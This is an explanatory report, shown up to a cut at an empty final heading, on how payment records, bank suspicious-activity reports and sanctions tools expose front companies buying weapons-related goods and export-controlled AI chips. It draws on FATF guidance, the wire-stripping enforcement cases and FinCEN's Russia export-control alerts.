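# Proliferation-finance intelligence: tracing payments behind front companies, from nuclear procurement to AI accelerators

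## What proliferation finance is and how a covert purchase is paid for

Proliferation finance is raising, moving or supplying money for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the missiles that carry them, or the goods and technology used to make them. Much of the money that crosses borders goes to ordinary industrial firms, because a state that wants to enrich uranium or build a missile needs vacuum pumps, pressure gauges, machine tools and special steels, and often cannot make all of them at home. Where other governments restrict what it may buy, its agents buy covertly, usually through companies that hide the real customer. The supplier still expects payment, and proliferation-finance intelligence uses the records of such payments, along with banks' reports of suspicious customers and governments' sanctions powers, to work out who is buying and for whom.

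Proliferation finance has no single legal definition. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation finance, defines it broadly. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) covers anyone who raises, moves or makes available funds or other assets for weapons proliferation. The older definition in FATF's *Combating Proliferation Financing* (2010) is narrower in that it requires a breach of national law or international obligations. It does not require knowledge or intent, so a bank that processes the payment in good faith has still financed proliferation under that definition, though national law determines whether it has committed a crime.

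The US Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the risk as people, entities or states raising, moving or using funds to acquire goods, technology or expertise. It names North Korea, Iran and Russia among the main threats and describes a growing role for Chinese individuals and companies in sanctions evasion. UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in late September 2025, so Iran now faces UN asset freezes on named people and organisations again, as North Korea does. The assessment also covers drug cartels, because the US government now designates illicit fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction.

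### Raising the money, moving it and paying suppliers

*The Financing of Nuclear and Other Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation* (Brewer, 2018) divides the financial side of a weapons programme into three stages. From 2010 to 2015, Jonathan Brewer was the financial expert on the UN panel that monitored sanctions on Iran.

The first stage is fundraising. Most of the money comes from the state's own budget, and a government under pressure may add the profits of trading companies abroad or the proceeds of crime. When Brewer wrote, he knew of no public evidence that criminal proceeds had paid for a weapons programme, though he thought it possible. By 2025, FATF had attributed billions of dollars in North Korean revenue to cyberattacks on cryptocurrency businesses, including the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange ByBit that February.

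Next the state has to get the money into the international financial system. If it is under no financial sanctions, a local bank can send the funds abroad. If its banks have lost access to that system, its agents may deposit cash in a neighbouring country or use front companies abroad as unlicensed money remitters. Front companies can also do business on one another's behalf and keep a ledger of who owes what, so that little money moves between them.

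In the procurement stage, the state or its agents pay for goods, technology and shipping. Procurement networks prefer good equipment from reputable manufacturers, and Brewer points out that these manufacturers expect payment through conventional banks and assurances that the business is legitimate. A covert programme therefore most needs the ordinary banking system at this stage. A young programme has to buy much of its equipment abroad, so it spends a larger share of its money on procurement than a mature one, whose costs are mostly salaries, buildings and administration at home.

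The public evidence is mostly about procurement. *Study of Typologies of Financing of WMD Proliferation* (Brewer 2017) presents case studies gathered for Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London. According to Brewer's 2018 paper, the great majority of the cases involve some procurement, perhaps 40 percent of those also show some disguising of funds, and fewer than 1 percent of all the cases concern fundraising. These shares probably reflect what outsiders can see as much as what proliferators do. Fundraising happens largely inside the proliferating country, where intelligence agencies may observe it but international banks generally do not.

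Sanctions change how covert purchases are paid for, as well as making them harder. Before 2011, Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Center, thought to be the main body behind the country's chemical weapons and missile programmes, ordered foreign goods through front companies. These companies paid through firms in tax havens, which the centre funded by wire transfer. After US and EU sanctions hit many of the front companies, the centre gave Syrian businessmen cash to buy on its behalf. In 2014 and 2015, after further sanctions, it directed businessmen to extend their existing trading networks abroad, particularly to reach Chinese suppliers. A foreign bank could presumably still see a businessman paying a supplier, but because the centre had given him cash, no wire transfer linked him to it.

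### Why it differs from money laundering

Brewer describes money laundering as circular, because criminals start with illicit money, disguise where it came from, and end up with money they can spend. Proliferation finance is linear, because the money goes from the state to a manufacturer and stays there. Much of a bank's monitoring is designed to detect money from illicit sources, but a procurement agent may be spending a ministry's lawful budget on a lawful product. The offence then lies in who will use the product or what they will use it for.

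The goods often reveal little about their intended use. Many are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons applications. A machine tool that helps repair cars, for example, may also make missile parts. Other goods are not on any control list. Using data from the UN panel on Iran, Brewer estimates that perhaps 10 percent of shipments to the country's nuclear and missile programmes included goods on the multilateral export-control lists. The rest were largely standard industrial items. If that figure is roughly right, a bank that checked every invoice perfectly against those lists would have let through about nine in ten shipments.

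Proliferation finance overlaps somewhat with money laundering. Somebody has to launder stolen cryptocurrency before a supplier will accept it, and the US Treasury's 2026 assessment groups front companies and intermediaries under money laundering techniques. But investigators have to start from different facts. FATF observes that proliferation cases depend more than laundering cases do on intelligence about breaches of export controls and sanctions, because the goods are often legal and only their use is illegal.

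### Who stands between the buyer and the supplier

The end user, say a missile factory or an enrichment plant, can act through a front company, a firm with a real or apparent business that hides the true buyer or purpose. The front company may approach a broker, who finds the goods, arranges the sale and orders from the supplier. FATF's *Proliferation Financing Report* (2008) describes this as an ordinary pattern of foreign trade that proliferators abuse. A buyer can use a front company, a broker, both or neither, and can pay the manufacturer through any intermediary it uses. Honest exporters use intermediaries too, so the presence of one is weak evidence of proliferation.

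Suppliers commonly know only the intermediary who placed the order, though some know more than they admit. Kassenova (2020), in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, distinguished complicit suppliers from those that are negligent or lack the resources for compliance. A firm can also be both deceived and compromised. MKS Instruments, an American company, obtained a US licence and sent pressure transducers to its subsidiary in China, believing the goods would stay in the country. A co-opted employee was part of the scheme to divert them.

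The parties' banks move the money. Each bank knows its own customer reasonably well but knows little about the rest of the chain. If it receives a description of the goods, the description is usually too vague for the bank to assess them. A bank that suspects something reports it to the financial intelligence unit, the national agency that analyses such reports. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A sanctions authority can designate a person or company, which usually freezes their assets and bars others from dealing with them. The US authority is the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The export-control agency decides whether the goods may leave the country and for whom. For most American dual-use goods, that agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

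A case from the United Arab Emirates shows most of the chain. In 2021 a company in a free zone applied for three permits to export about $25,000 worth of inverters, which are electrical devices on the country's export-control list. The nuclear regulator noticed that the shipping and sales documents gave different sellers and countries of origin. Investigators found that the shipping document was forged and that the supposed seller dealt mainly in nuts. After inspecting the applicant's premises, they concluded that the company was a front for a buyer in a country that FATF describes only as high-risk. Customs seized the goods, and the financial intelligence unit and the central bank froze three accounts holding about $9,500.

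### Checking names and checking activities

Governments ask banks to look for proliferation finance by checking whether a named party is involved (list-based controls) and by checking what the goods are and where they are going (activity-based controls).

Software can do much of the first job by comparing a bank's customers and counterparties with lists of sanctioned names. Aliases, spelling variants and missing birth dates produce many false matches, which staff have to clear. But the bank already holds the names, and an authority has already decided which ones are sanctioned. Brewer found that most financial institutions rely on this kind of screening and that regulators generally require nothing more.

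The second job needs facts that the bank may never receive. UN Security Council Resolution 1737 of 2006 required states to prevent financial services to Iran connected with the supply of prohibited items, whoever the parties were. Such prohibitions bind UN members, but a later FATF consultation draft noted that they fall outside FATF's own Recommendations. FATF's *Guidance Regarding the Implementation of Activity-Based Financial Prohibitions* (2007) lists information a bank might need to comply: details of the item, its end use and end user, copies of export licences and the purpose of the transaction. Whether the bank can get any of this depends on the payment method, its role in the transaction and whether it deals directly with the customer. The guidance therefore suggested that banks first identify high-risk customers and transactions, then collect the extra information for those. In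 practice, this means that banks still rely partly on assessing customers to enforce a prohibition that concerns goods.

Interpreting "dual use" may also require technical knowledge, which is why Singapore's financial regulator considers it impractical in a first-level check, according to ICC India. *Decoding Sanctions*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that governments define restricted goods by customs codes while banks sort their customers by industry codes, so the two classifications do not match. According to McKinney and Stoltenberg (2025), compliance teams in trade finance that do check goods mainly use older technology that relies on lists, manual review or both.

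In 2010 FATF warned that if the duty were pushed onto banks anyway, they could drop an entire manufacturing sector or country. They could also refuse to proceed until the export-control agency certified that no licence was needed, which would swamp the agency with requests about harmless goods. FATF concluded that financial measures supplement export controls and cannot replace them. In guidance described by Global Trade Review's *ICC issues guidance on “challenging” proliferation financing rules*, the International Chamber of Commerce likewise considers screening more effective when it focuses on customers and counterparties than when it relies on a list of goods alone.

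Checking payments against a list of names only catches companies that somebody has already identified, so payments from a front company registered last month will pass. Lists also depend on political agreement. The Security Council never agreed on sanctions against the Indian and Pakistani nuclear programmes, and Brewer thinks bank staff have had little requirement or incentive to look out for either. Staff can sometimes also judge whether a customer's behaviour makes sense. A clerk can find it odd that a nut trader is selling inverters without knowing what an inverter does, but only if the clerk sees the invoice.

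### Starting, extending or proving a case

Nearly every procurement case that reaches a court or a government report includes some bank records, so it is easy to overestimate what payment tracing contributed. Payment data can start an inquiry by giving investigators their first reason to look, extend it from a known party to people or companies nobody had suspected, or help prove the case after another source has exposed the scheme. Proof matters a great deal to prosecutors, but if payment tracing can only provide proof, it will not find a purchase that no one has noticed.

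Two French companies bought American dual-use electronics and resold them, through a series of entities, to a sanctioned company in Russia. French authorities worked from negative news coverage and banks' reports, and FATF cites the case as an example of bank reports helping to start an investigation. But the banks filed those reports after Tracfin, the French financial intelligence unit, had issued a "call for vigilance" about the owner and his companies, so the case is at best a partial example of payment data providing the first lead.

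The case for extending proliferation-finance intelligence to chips looks stronger. In 2017 Canadian police told FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence unit, that they suspected an electronics company of shipping controlled integrated circuits. Reports on the company's accounts showed transfers from possible transhipment countries, some of them from a different country than the sender's stated address. The police later said that FINTRAC's information had triggered a new investigation and identified subjects they hadn't known about.

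The Emirati case began with a permit check. According to FATF, the forged papers and the inspection exposed the front company, while the bank accounts mainly gave the authorities something to freeze. The financial work therefore came late in the case and did not provide the proof.

Governments chose these examples for a report on good practice, and the same report says effective investigations and prosecutions are scarce. The examples therefore show how payment data can be used, but not how often each use succeeds.

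The same questions arise for AI accelerators, the chips built to train and run AI systems. The United States restricts their export to China, so a buyer who cannot order them openly has a reason to buy through a front company. Because the chips are ordinary commercial products elsewhere, the payment for a diverted shipment may look like routine trade until someone establishes where the chips went.

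## What a cross-border payment records and what a front company hides

In a made-up example, a company in a restricted country wants servers that it cannot lawfully order from the United States. It pays a front company abroad $8.4 million, the front company pays a US reseller $8 million for the servers, and the reseller buys them from the manufacturer for $7.5 million. The front company and the reseller each keep the difference as their margin.

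The purchase takes three separate payments, and each bank has records of only some of them.

| Bank | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| End user's bank | Its customer sending $8.4 million to the front company, the front company's bank, and any reference text | The front company's order to the US reseller |
| Front company's bank | $8.4 million arriving and $8 million leaving, plus the front company's registration papers, declared business and stated owner | Where the servers go after delivery, and whether the stated owner is the real one |
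| Front company's bank's US correspondent | The names, accounts and addresses of the front company and the reseller, the amount, and any reference text. It sees the end user's payment only if that passed through it too | The front company's customer file, the contract, and the end user's connection to this order |
| Reseller's bank | Its customer receiving $8 million from a foreign company and paying the manufacturer $7.5 million | Who funded the foreign company, and where the servers end up |
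| Manufacturer's bank | $7.5 million from a US reseller | That there is a foreign buyer at all |

The front company's bank has the best view of the payments, because it can see that a firm with little history received a large sum from a restricted country and sent most of it to an American electronics seller. But trading companies normally buy from one firm and sell to another, so this pattern is suspicious only if something else about the customer is also suspicious. If the bank files a suspicious transaction report, the report normally goes to its own country's financial intelligence unit, and American investigators may never learn of it.

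One large American bank could also happen to be the correspondent, the reseller's bank and the manufacturer's bank. If the end user had paid through it too, it would hold records of all three payments. Someone would still have to connect them, and the amounts and dates would not match.

### Correspondent accounts and dollar clearing

The front company's bank has no branch in the United States, so it keeps a dollar account, called a correspondent account, at an American bank. To pay the reseller, it instructs the American bank to take $8 million from that account and send it to the reseller's bank. The American bank sends the money directly if the two banks have accounts with each other, and otherwise through a US payment system. Settling dollar payments between banks this way is called dollar clearing. The dollars never leave the United States, because the foreign bank's balance was already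 there.

Banks often settle a payment in the country whose currency it uses, so a dollar payment between two Asian companies can pass through a New York bank that has never dealt with either company. The Basel Committee's *Due diligence and transparency regarding cover payment messages* (2009), guidance from an international group of banking supervisors, describes two forms such a payment can take, which give the bank in the middle very different amounts of information.

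In a serial payment, each bank passes the full instruction to the next, so every bank in the chain receives the names of the payer and the payee. The traditional format for this instruction was the MT 103 message on SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for most international payments.

In a cover payment, the payer's bank sends the MT 103 straight to the payee's bank and settles the payment separately through correspondent banks, using a second message, the MT 202. Banks mainly use cover payments to avoid time-zone delays and reduce costs. The MT 202 used to contain no information about the customers. If the end user's bank had paid the front company's bank this way, the American correspondents would have moved $8.4 million knowing only that one foreign bank was paying another.

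The Basel Committee warned that someone could choose this format to conceal names. SWIFT planned to replace it in November 2009 with the MT 202 COV, which had to include both the payer and the payee. The network would reject any message that left either field blank.

With the names, the American bank can check both companies against sanctions lists, but it still has little idea why one is paying the other. As the Basel Committee points out, neither company is its customer, so it usually cannot tell from a single payment whether the business makes sense. It can look for suspicious patterns across many payments and, if it finds them in payments from one foreign bank, reconsider its relationship with that bank.

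### What the message contains

A payment message identifies the originator (the payer), the beneficiary (the payee), their accounts, the banks involved, the amount and the date. It also has room for reference text, where a company might enter an invoice number and a few words about the goods. "Invoice 2291, IT equipment" would be a normal entry for $8 million worth of servers.

Older MT messages often combine several details in a block of free text. A newer standard, ISO 20022, provides a separate field for each, so software can tell a street name from a company name. SWIFT's changeover period for cross-border payment instructions ended in November 2025. FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation* expects structured data to reduce false matches in sanctions screening and manual work in investigations. It also warns that payment systems can shorten or lose information when they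 convert messages between formats, particularly on the last domestic stretch of an international payment.

ISO 20022 payment messages have fields for an "ultimate debtor" and an "ultimate creditor", the parties on whose behalf the payer and payee are acting. A front company that filled in the "ultimate debtor" field honestly would name the end user. But a firm that buys servers in its own name and resells them can leave the field empty and claim, with some justification, to be the real purchaser.

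FATF's Recommendation 16 sets out what information must accompany a payment. FATF (2025) announced a revision on 18 June 2025. Countries may exempt payments of up to $1,000 or €1,000 from the full requirements. Above that threshold, a cross-border payment must include both parties' names and account numbers, the payer's address, and the payee's country and town. If the payer is a person, it must also include their date of birth. The payer's bank must verify the payer's details but need not verify the payee's.

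For companies, the revised standard adds an identifier, where one exists, which can be a business identifier code (BIC), a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), or an official number such as a tax number. The FATF text quoted by GLEIF, the foundation behind the LEI system, lists the three as alternatives, although GLEIF itself describes the LEI as the key identifier. A bank cannot reject a payment merely because a company has none of them. Still, an identifier could be quite useful for finding front companies because it links a payment to a company record, which may show that a firm spending $8 million on servers is four months old. An official number helps less if the register behind it is closed to the public, as some are.

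FATF expects countries to implement the revision fully by the end of 2030. This lead time is unusually long, since FATF changes typically take effect immediately (CGAP, *The FATF's Revised Travel Rule*). In October 2025 FATF published the method it will use to assess compliance. It opened a consultation on the draft guidance on 24 June 2026 (FATF, 2026), with responses due by 21 August (A&O Shearman, *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency*). The guidance will not be binding. Each jurisdiction also has to adopt the revisions itself (Mayer Brown, *FATF Revises AML Standards For Certain Funds Transfers*, 2025), so what a payment message must contain will depend on national law for some years.

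All three payments in the example could comply fully with the revised standard without any message linking the end user to the manufacturer. Under the standard, a payment chain runs from the institution that receives the customer's instruction to the one that holds the payee's account. Converting currency does not by itself start a new chain, but a new instruction does, and the front company gives one when it pays the reseller.

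The last payment, between two American companies, could contain even less information. FATF allows a domestic transfer to include only the payer's account number or a transaction reference, if the payer's bank can supply the remaining details within three business days. FATF does not require domestic or international payments to include information about goods or their end use.

### Letters of credit and open account

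Banks learn more about a sale when they help finance it. Under a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay the seller once the seller presents specified documents, usually including an invoice and a transport document. Bank staff check that the documents match the agreed terms. If the front company bought its servers this way, the banks involved would probably see the model, quantity, price and delivery address.

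The bank would not necessarily see the end user. The invoice and transport document would cover delivery to the front company, and a later shipment to the end user would need separate papers that the bank had no reason to request. Banks also examine documents, not goods, so a good forgery can pass. The main benefit of the documents is that they give the bank something to question, such as why a small trading firm needs so much computing equipment or why a firm in one country wants delivery in another.

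In open-account trade, the seller ships the goods and the buyer pays later by ordinary transfer. The banks usually see only the payment message unless they ask for the invoice. They see just as little when a buyer pays in advance by transfer. People in the trade-finance industry commonly estimate that open account makes up roughly 80 percent of world trade. If that is close to right, reading trade documents more closely would improve checks on only a minority of purchases, and a front company could avoid those checks by paying as most importers do.

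### How banks removed names from messages

Several large banks got sanctioned customers' payments through American sanctions filters by editing the payment messages. Staff at Lloyds, a British bank, called this "repairing" or "stripping". The Department of Justice's *Lloyds TSB Bank Plc Agrees to Forfeit $350 Million* (2009) describes how, from as early as 1995 until January 2007, they deleted customer names, bank names and addresses from payments involving Iran, Sudan and other sanctioned countries. The payments then appeared to come from Lloyds itself. More than $350 million passed through American correspondent banks, and Lloyds forfeited $350 million.

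The scheme seems to have been uncovered through an unrelated investigation rather than by the American banks' filters. The Manhattan District Attorney's announcement, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement with Britain's Lloyds Bank* (2009), traces the case to a 2006 inquiry into the Alavi Foundation and the Assa Corporation, which jointly owned an office building on Fifth Avenue. Investigators were examining the two organisations' ties to the Iranian government when they found evidence in financial records that Lloyds was moving money for Iranian banks. The Justice Department was already investigating similar conduct elsewhere.

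According to Courthouse News, the Credit Suisse case grew out of the same inquiry. The Department of Justice's *Credit Suisse Agrees to Forfeit $536 Million* says that in 1998 the bank gave its Iranian clients a pamphlet on how to format dollar payments to avoid the filters, and promised that an employee would check each message by hand. According to a Department of Justice court filing, bank staff removed names, abbreviated them, or replaced them with "one of our customers".

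Credit Suisse also used cover payments to keep information from New York. According to the U.S. Treasury Department, an employee observed in 1998 that the New York office would have had to freeze the assets if it had received that information. In July 2004, a Swiss rule began requiring banks to disclose the remitter in payment orders. Credit Suisse then banned the phrase "Order of a Customer" in international transfers, but it told its Iranian clients about other ways to route dollars through the United States. Employees kept altering messages until 2006. The bank forfeited $536 million in 2009.

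Standard Chartered's case involved far more money, though it is harder to say how much of it was illegal. The Institute for Science and International Security's *British Bank Accused of Doing Massive Illegal Iran Business Settles* reports that New York State's financial regulator accused the bank of stripping information from more than 60,000 Iranian transactions between 2001 and 2007. In the settlement, quoted by the blog emptywheel, the bank agreed that the conduct involved at least $250 billion in transactions. Some of these may not have violated US sanctions, because until late 2008 US law allowed foreign banks to clear some Iranian payments in dollars.

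Standard Chartered says an internal investigation led it to report the matter voluntarily. It paid the state regulator $340 million in August 2012 and other American authorities $327 million that December, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Standard Chartered pays US$327m in wire stripping settlement* (2012). Dorsey & Whitney's *British Banks Pay Big for BSA/AML Violations* (2012) puts OFAC's share of the December settlement at $132 million. The bank settled again in 2019, agreeing to penalties that JD Supra puts at more than $1 billion in total.

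Stripping hides names from the next bank, but the first bank may still have the original instruction in its files, and an investigator who obtains it can compare it with the message the bank sent on. Lloyds agreed to review its records and identify the real parties to the stripped payments. Credit Suisse analysed its transactions from 2002 to 2007 and gave the results to OFAC.

### When every name in the message is true

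A front company opens a bank account in its own name, with genuine registration papers. When it pays a reseller, the payment message correctly names the payer and payee and gives the number of a real invoice. Neither company is on a sanctions list, so the software at the American bank handling the payment lets it through.

No earlier version of the message would show who wanted the servers either, because nobody ever entered that information. The message also need not identify the front company's owner, since Recommendation 16 calls for a company's name, address and identifier but not its shareholders. One of the revision's main additions, a check for payments that reach an unintended recipient, is aimed at fraud and error, but in the example the front company and the reseller are the recipients the payers intended.

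An account number can mislead even when the names on a payment are accurate. Banks and payment firms issue virtual account numbers, which redirect incoming money to another account, sometimes at a different institution. These numbers have ordinary uses, such as matching payments to invoices. But other banks usually cannot tell that a number is virtual, so a payment may appear to stay in one country when the receiving account is in another. Under the revised Recommendation 16, account numbers should not disguise the country of the institution holding the account. FATF mostly leaves it to the issuers to find out who is using virtual numbers, because the sending bank will not know.

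A bank or investigator therefore has to look beyond the payment message to recognise a front company. FinCEN's (2025) advisory on Iran describes front companies that are often newly incorporated, have little or no web presence, and move large sums without a clear business purpose. Some share an address or trading partners with companies that have known links to Iran, or have a history of shipping goods there. Checking for these signs requires company registers, trade data and the account's history, and the American correspondent bank may have none of these. FinCEN also cautions that no single sign is enough. Many honest trading companies are new and have poor websites.

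### Payments outside dollar clearing

If a buyer pays in euros or yuan, banks that deal in that currency settle the payment, and no American bank has to be involved. The banks at each end still have the payment message, their customers' files and the account histories. The evidence is much the same as for a dollar payment, but it is held in countries whose authorities may have less interest in an American export rule.

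For instant payments in the European Union, banks check their own customers against the EU sanctions list at least once a day instead of screening each transaction. In the server example, the US reseller probably wants dollars, so switching currencies would more easily hide the end user's payment from American view than the front company's payment.

Exchange houses and money remitters can settle most of what they owe each other without sending money. Suppose one exchange house owes another $8.4 million for customer payments and is owed $8.1 million for payments in the other direction. They can offset these debts and transfer only the $300,000 difference. The banks handling the transfer see the two exchange houses and the $300,000, but not the server purchase. Iranian networks use exchange houses together with front companies, and hawala dealers in many countries also settle by offsetting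 debts.

FATF exempts these net settlements from the information requirements, but each customer payment behind them should still have its own record of who paid whom. A remittance business that controls both ends of a payment has to consider information from both when deciding whether to report a suspicion. The exemption does not cover a customer payment presented as a settlement between institutions, but FATF does not expect intermediary banks to break a net settlement down into its parts. To trace the $8.4 million, an investigator would probably need the exchange houses' ledgers, which may be impossible to get if the houses are unlicensed or their government will not cooperate.

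Cash breaks the connection between payments more completely. When a customer funds a transfer from an account at another institution, the revised Recommendation 16 requires the payment message to identify that account, but this does not apply to cash. A bank or remitter that accepts the cash should still identify the person handing it over and keep a record of the transfer. That record can lead investigators to a courier or a front company, but seldom to whoever supplied the cash. Cash is also impractical for large payments, because $8 million in notes is hard to carry and even harder to explain to a bank.

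Stablecoins are crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. A public blockchain permanently records the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time of each transfer. Anyone can inspect this record, which makes the transfer more open than a bank transfer, but the record does not show who controls the addresses. Under FATF's standards, a crypto exchange or similar business has to collect the names of the payer and payee and send them through a separate channel to the business at the other end. If the end user and the front company hold their tokens without using such a business, nobody has to collect or send the names.

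If the reseller does not accept stablecoins, the front company would have to sell its tokens for dollars. The exchange that bought them would have a customer file and a record of the bank transfer it made to pay for them.

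## How bank reports become investigative leads

In the United States, a suspicious activity report (SAR) can point investigators to bank records they did not know existed. A financial institution must file a SAR with FinCEN if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves criminal money, has no apparent lawful purpose, or uses the institution to facilitate a crime, such as evading export controls.

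### From an alert to an investigation

In the made-up server purchase, a front company abroad pays a US reseller $8 million. Suppose the reseller's bank is the first to notice something odd. When it opened the account, the bank recorded what the reseller sold, who owned the business and what payments it expected to receive. If nearly all the reseller's customers since then have been American businesses, an $8 million payment from a four-month-old foreign trading company is unusual, and the bank's monitoring software may produce an alert.

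An analyst at the bank then has to decide whether the payment is suspicious or merely unusual. The analyst can review the account's history, look for the foreign company's website and address, and ask the reseller for the invoice and the end user's name. A bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a SAR, which can make staff wary of asking questions. FinCEN and the banking regulators addressed this in a joint statement in September 2026. According to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, they explained that the secrecy rule covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying facts. A bank may therefore ask a customer what a transaction is for.

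If the reseller names a plausible customer and produces an export licence, the analyst will probably close the alert. If it refuses to name the end user, the bank has good reason to file a report. The duty to file generally applies to transactions above $5,000, according to another law firm's summary, Paul Weiss' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice*, though a bank may also report smaller or attempted payments.

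A suspicious activity report (SAR) consists of a written narrative and a set of fixed fields. For suspected export-control evasion, the joint notice *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023) asks banks to put a search term in the narrative and in one of the fields, write "Export Evasion" beside a box for other suspicious activity, and add an industry code for the product if they know it. It also asks for whatever the bank has on the companies' owners, the shipping firms and the other banks involved. The bank must keep the report and its supporting documents for five years and hand them over if FinCEN or an appropriate law enforcement agency asks. Investigators learn from the SAR that the supporting documents exist, and can later use them to prove a case.

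The search term is needed because financial institutions file so many SARs, 4.8 million in the 2025 fiscal year according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. FinCEN's staff can compare reports from banks that don't know of one another's suspicions. The reseller's bank might have named the front company. A correspondent bank might have reported another firm at the same address, and a third bank might have reported a second American supplier with the same foreign customer. Each report would be of little use alone, but together they suggest a buying network.

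FinCEN sent about 540 analytical reports to law enforcement and other users that year. Agencies also search the data themselves. Some 464 federal, state and local agencies have access to FinCEN's search tool, and their users ran about 2.5 million searches on it. Federal partners whose own systems connect to the data ran more than 61 million additional searches.

BIS agents combine the bank reports with the bureau's own enforcement data. They can then open an investigation, add to an existing one, or stop a shipment before it leaves. BIS can also put the foreign buyer on the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to obtain a licence before selling it specified goods. A listing does not require a criminal conviction, so BIS can use it against people whom American courts will probably never try. However, a listing does little to stop an owner who is willing to register another front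 company.

BIS does not appear to publish the share of its cases that begin with a SAR, but IRS criminal investigators publish a similar figure. In fiscal 2025, 11.7 percent of the investigations they opened originated from a report filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind SARs and reports of large cash transactions. However, 88.6 percent of the cases they opened had at least one such report on the main subject. The share of export cases that start with a bank report may differ, but it is probably not higher, since tax investigators work on money all the time and export agents often begin with goods.

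A survey of people who use FinCEN's search tool is more favorable. Of about 1,400 respondents, 90 percent said the data helped identify new leads. FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit the results' usefulness. In addition, a user who opened one case from a SAR and fifty from other sources could answer yes.

### Sharing information before and after a report

A bank sees only its own part of a payment chain, and US law offers some ways around this limit. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, law enforcement agencies can ask FinCEN to send a list of names to financial institutions, which check for accounts or transactions involving those people or companies. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN handled 1,065 requests covering 6,883 subjects. The requests went to 13,887 institutions and produced 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject.

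That is a powerful way to extend a case, because an investigator who already has a company's name can learn which banks it uses without guessing. But the agency must first have a reasonable suspicion, based on credible evidence, of terrorism or money laundering. An agent who suspects only an export violation would also have to establish a suspicion of laundering, which can be difficult when the buyer's money comes from a lawful budget.

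Section 314(b) lets registered financial institutions share information with one another to identify possible money laundering or terrorist activity. In the server example, the reseller's bank could ask the American correspondent bank what else the front company had been paying for. The front company's own bank, which can see the most about its finances, is abroad and would normally be outside the scheme. Participation is voluntary. More than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal 2025, but only about 1,690 mentioned the scheme in a SAR. Those mentions appeared in about 65,480 reports, around 1.4 percent of the total.

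FinCEN also runs the FinCEN Exchange, a voluntary programme of meetings with banks, law enforcement and national security agencies. Officials can describe a current scheme, and banks can explain which parts of it they could recognise. One series of meetings concerns Iran, and FinCEN listed its export-control alerts among the resources for another meeting.

Reports that foreign banks file with their own authorities may reach FinCEN through the Egmont Group, a network of 182 national financial intelligence units. In fiscal 2025, foreign units sent FinCEN 888 unsolicited disclosures, covering all types of crime. For a front company in a place like Dubai or Singapore, this may be the only way its bank's suspicions reach an American investigator, and it depends on the foreign unit deciding they are worth sharing.

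### What the Russia alerts produced

Before 2022, American banks did not traditionally look for export-control violations by their customers. In June of that year, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FinCEN and BIS jointly asked them to start. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* counts 22 red flags in this first alert. The alert also covered transshipment, the routing of goods to Russia through third countries. A second alert in May 2023 described newer restrictions, including some on semiconductors and simpler goods. Banks that suspected evasion were to mark their SARs "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS".

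FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data*, published in September 2023, analyzes 333 reports, filed between 28 June 2022 and 12 July 2023, that mentioned the alerts. Depository institutions, mostly banks, filed 96 percent of them. Institutions were filing more than four million SARs a year at the time, so roughly one report in 14,000 mentioned the alerts.

The reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, or about $3 million each on average. That total includes attempted payments that were never completed, and it may count some money more than once because some reports continue or amend earlier ones, so it doesn't measure the value of smuggled goods. Some of the transactions date back to April 2016, long before the invasion.

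The reports named 1,795 subjects. Addresses in the United States accounted for 976 references, compared with 322 for Russia, 130 for China and 126 for Hong Kong. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had fewer than 50 each. The large American share may reflect who filed the reports more than who broke the rules. A US bank knows its own customers best, and an American manufacturer may not have known where its product would end up.

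Most of the companies that appeared to be involved in evasion had links to the electronics industry, but the transaction details usually did not identify the exact item. Bank staff worked out a company's line of business from its customer file, invoices where they had them, and public sources. A report about an "electronics company" therefore does not establish that anyone shipped a controlled component.

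Some leads came from changes in who was paying. An American maker of components for moving fluids received transfers from Russian companies between December 2021 and October 2022. Then a Central Asian company began paying it instead. Other Central Asian companies, often subsidiaries or affiliates of Russian ones, bought electronics or aircraft parts from suppliers that had previously dealt with the related Russian firms.

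This type of clue depends on a record of earlier trade. The controls on Russia tightened suddenly, and many of the suspicious relationships had begun before the invasion, so banks could compare the new payer with the old one. A bank looking for diverted AI accelerators could do the same only if the supplier had once sold openly to the Chinese customer and then replaced it with a customer elsewhere. If a front company buys from a reseller with no such history, the bank has no earlier payer to compare it with.

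FinCEN found that payments from companies trading with Russia, or buying American goods for Russian customers, often passed through correspondent accounts in the United States.

Matthew Axelrod, the BIS assistant secretary for export enforcement, said in FinCEN's press release that the bureau had used the reports to start investigations and to put companies on the Entity List. According to the analysis, bank reports also strengthened existing cases and, combined with BIS's own data, led to detentions and seizures of goods. This is better evidence than the French example that payment data can start an export case, because the French financial intelligence unit had already told banks whom to watch.

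The evidence would be much stronger if FinCEN had published outcome figures. It did not say how many investigations, seizures or Entity List additions came from the 333 reports, or how many of the reports turned out to involve a violation, so nobody can calculate their precision, the share of suspicions that were correct. Misses are even harder to count, because banks cannot report evasion they never noticed and there is no independent total to compare with the 333. The sample also contains only reports that mentioned the alerts, so FinCEN would have left out a report about a Russian buyer if the bank forgot to include the search term.

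### A search term for evasion elsewhere

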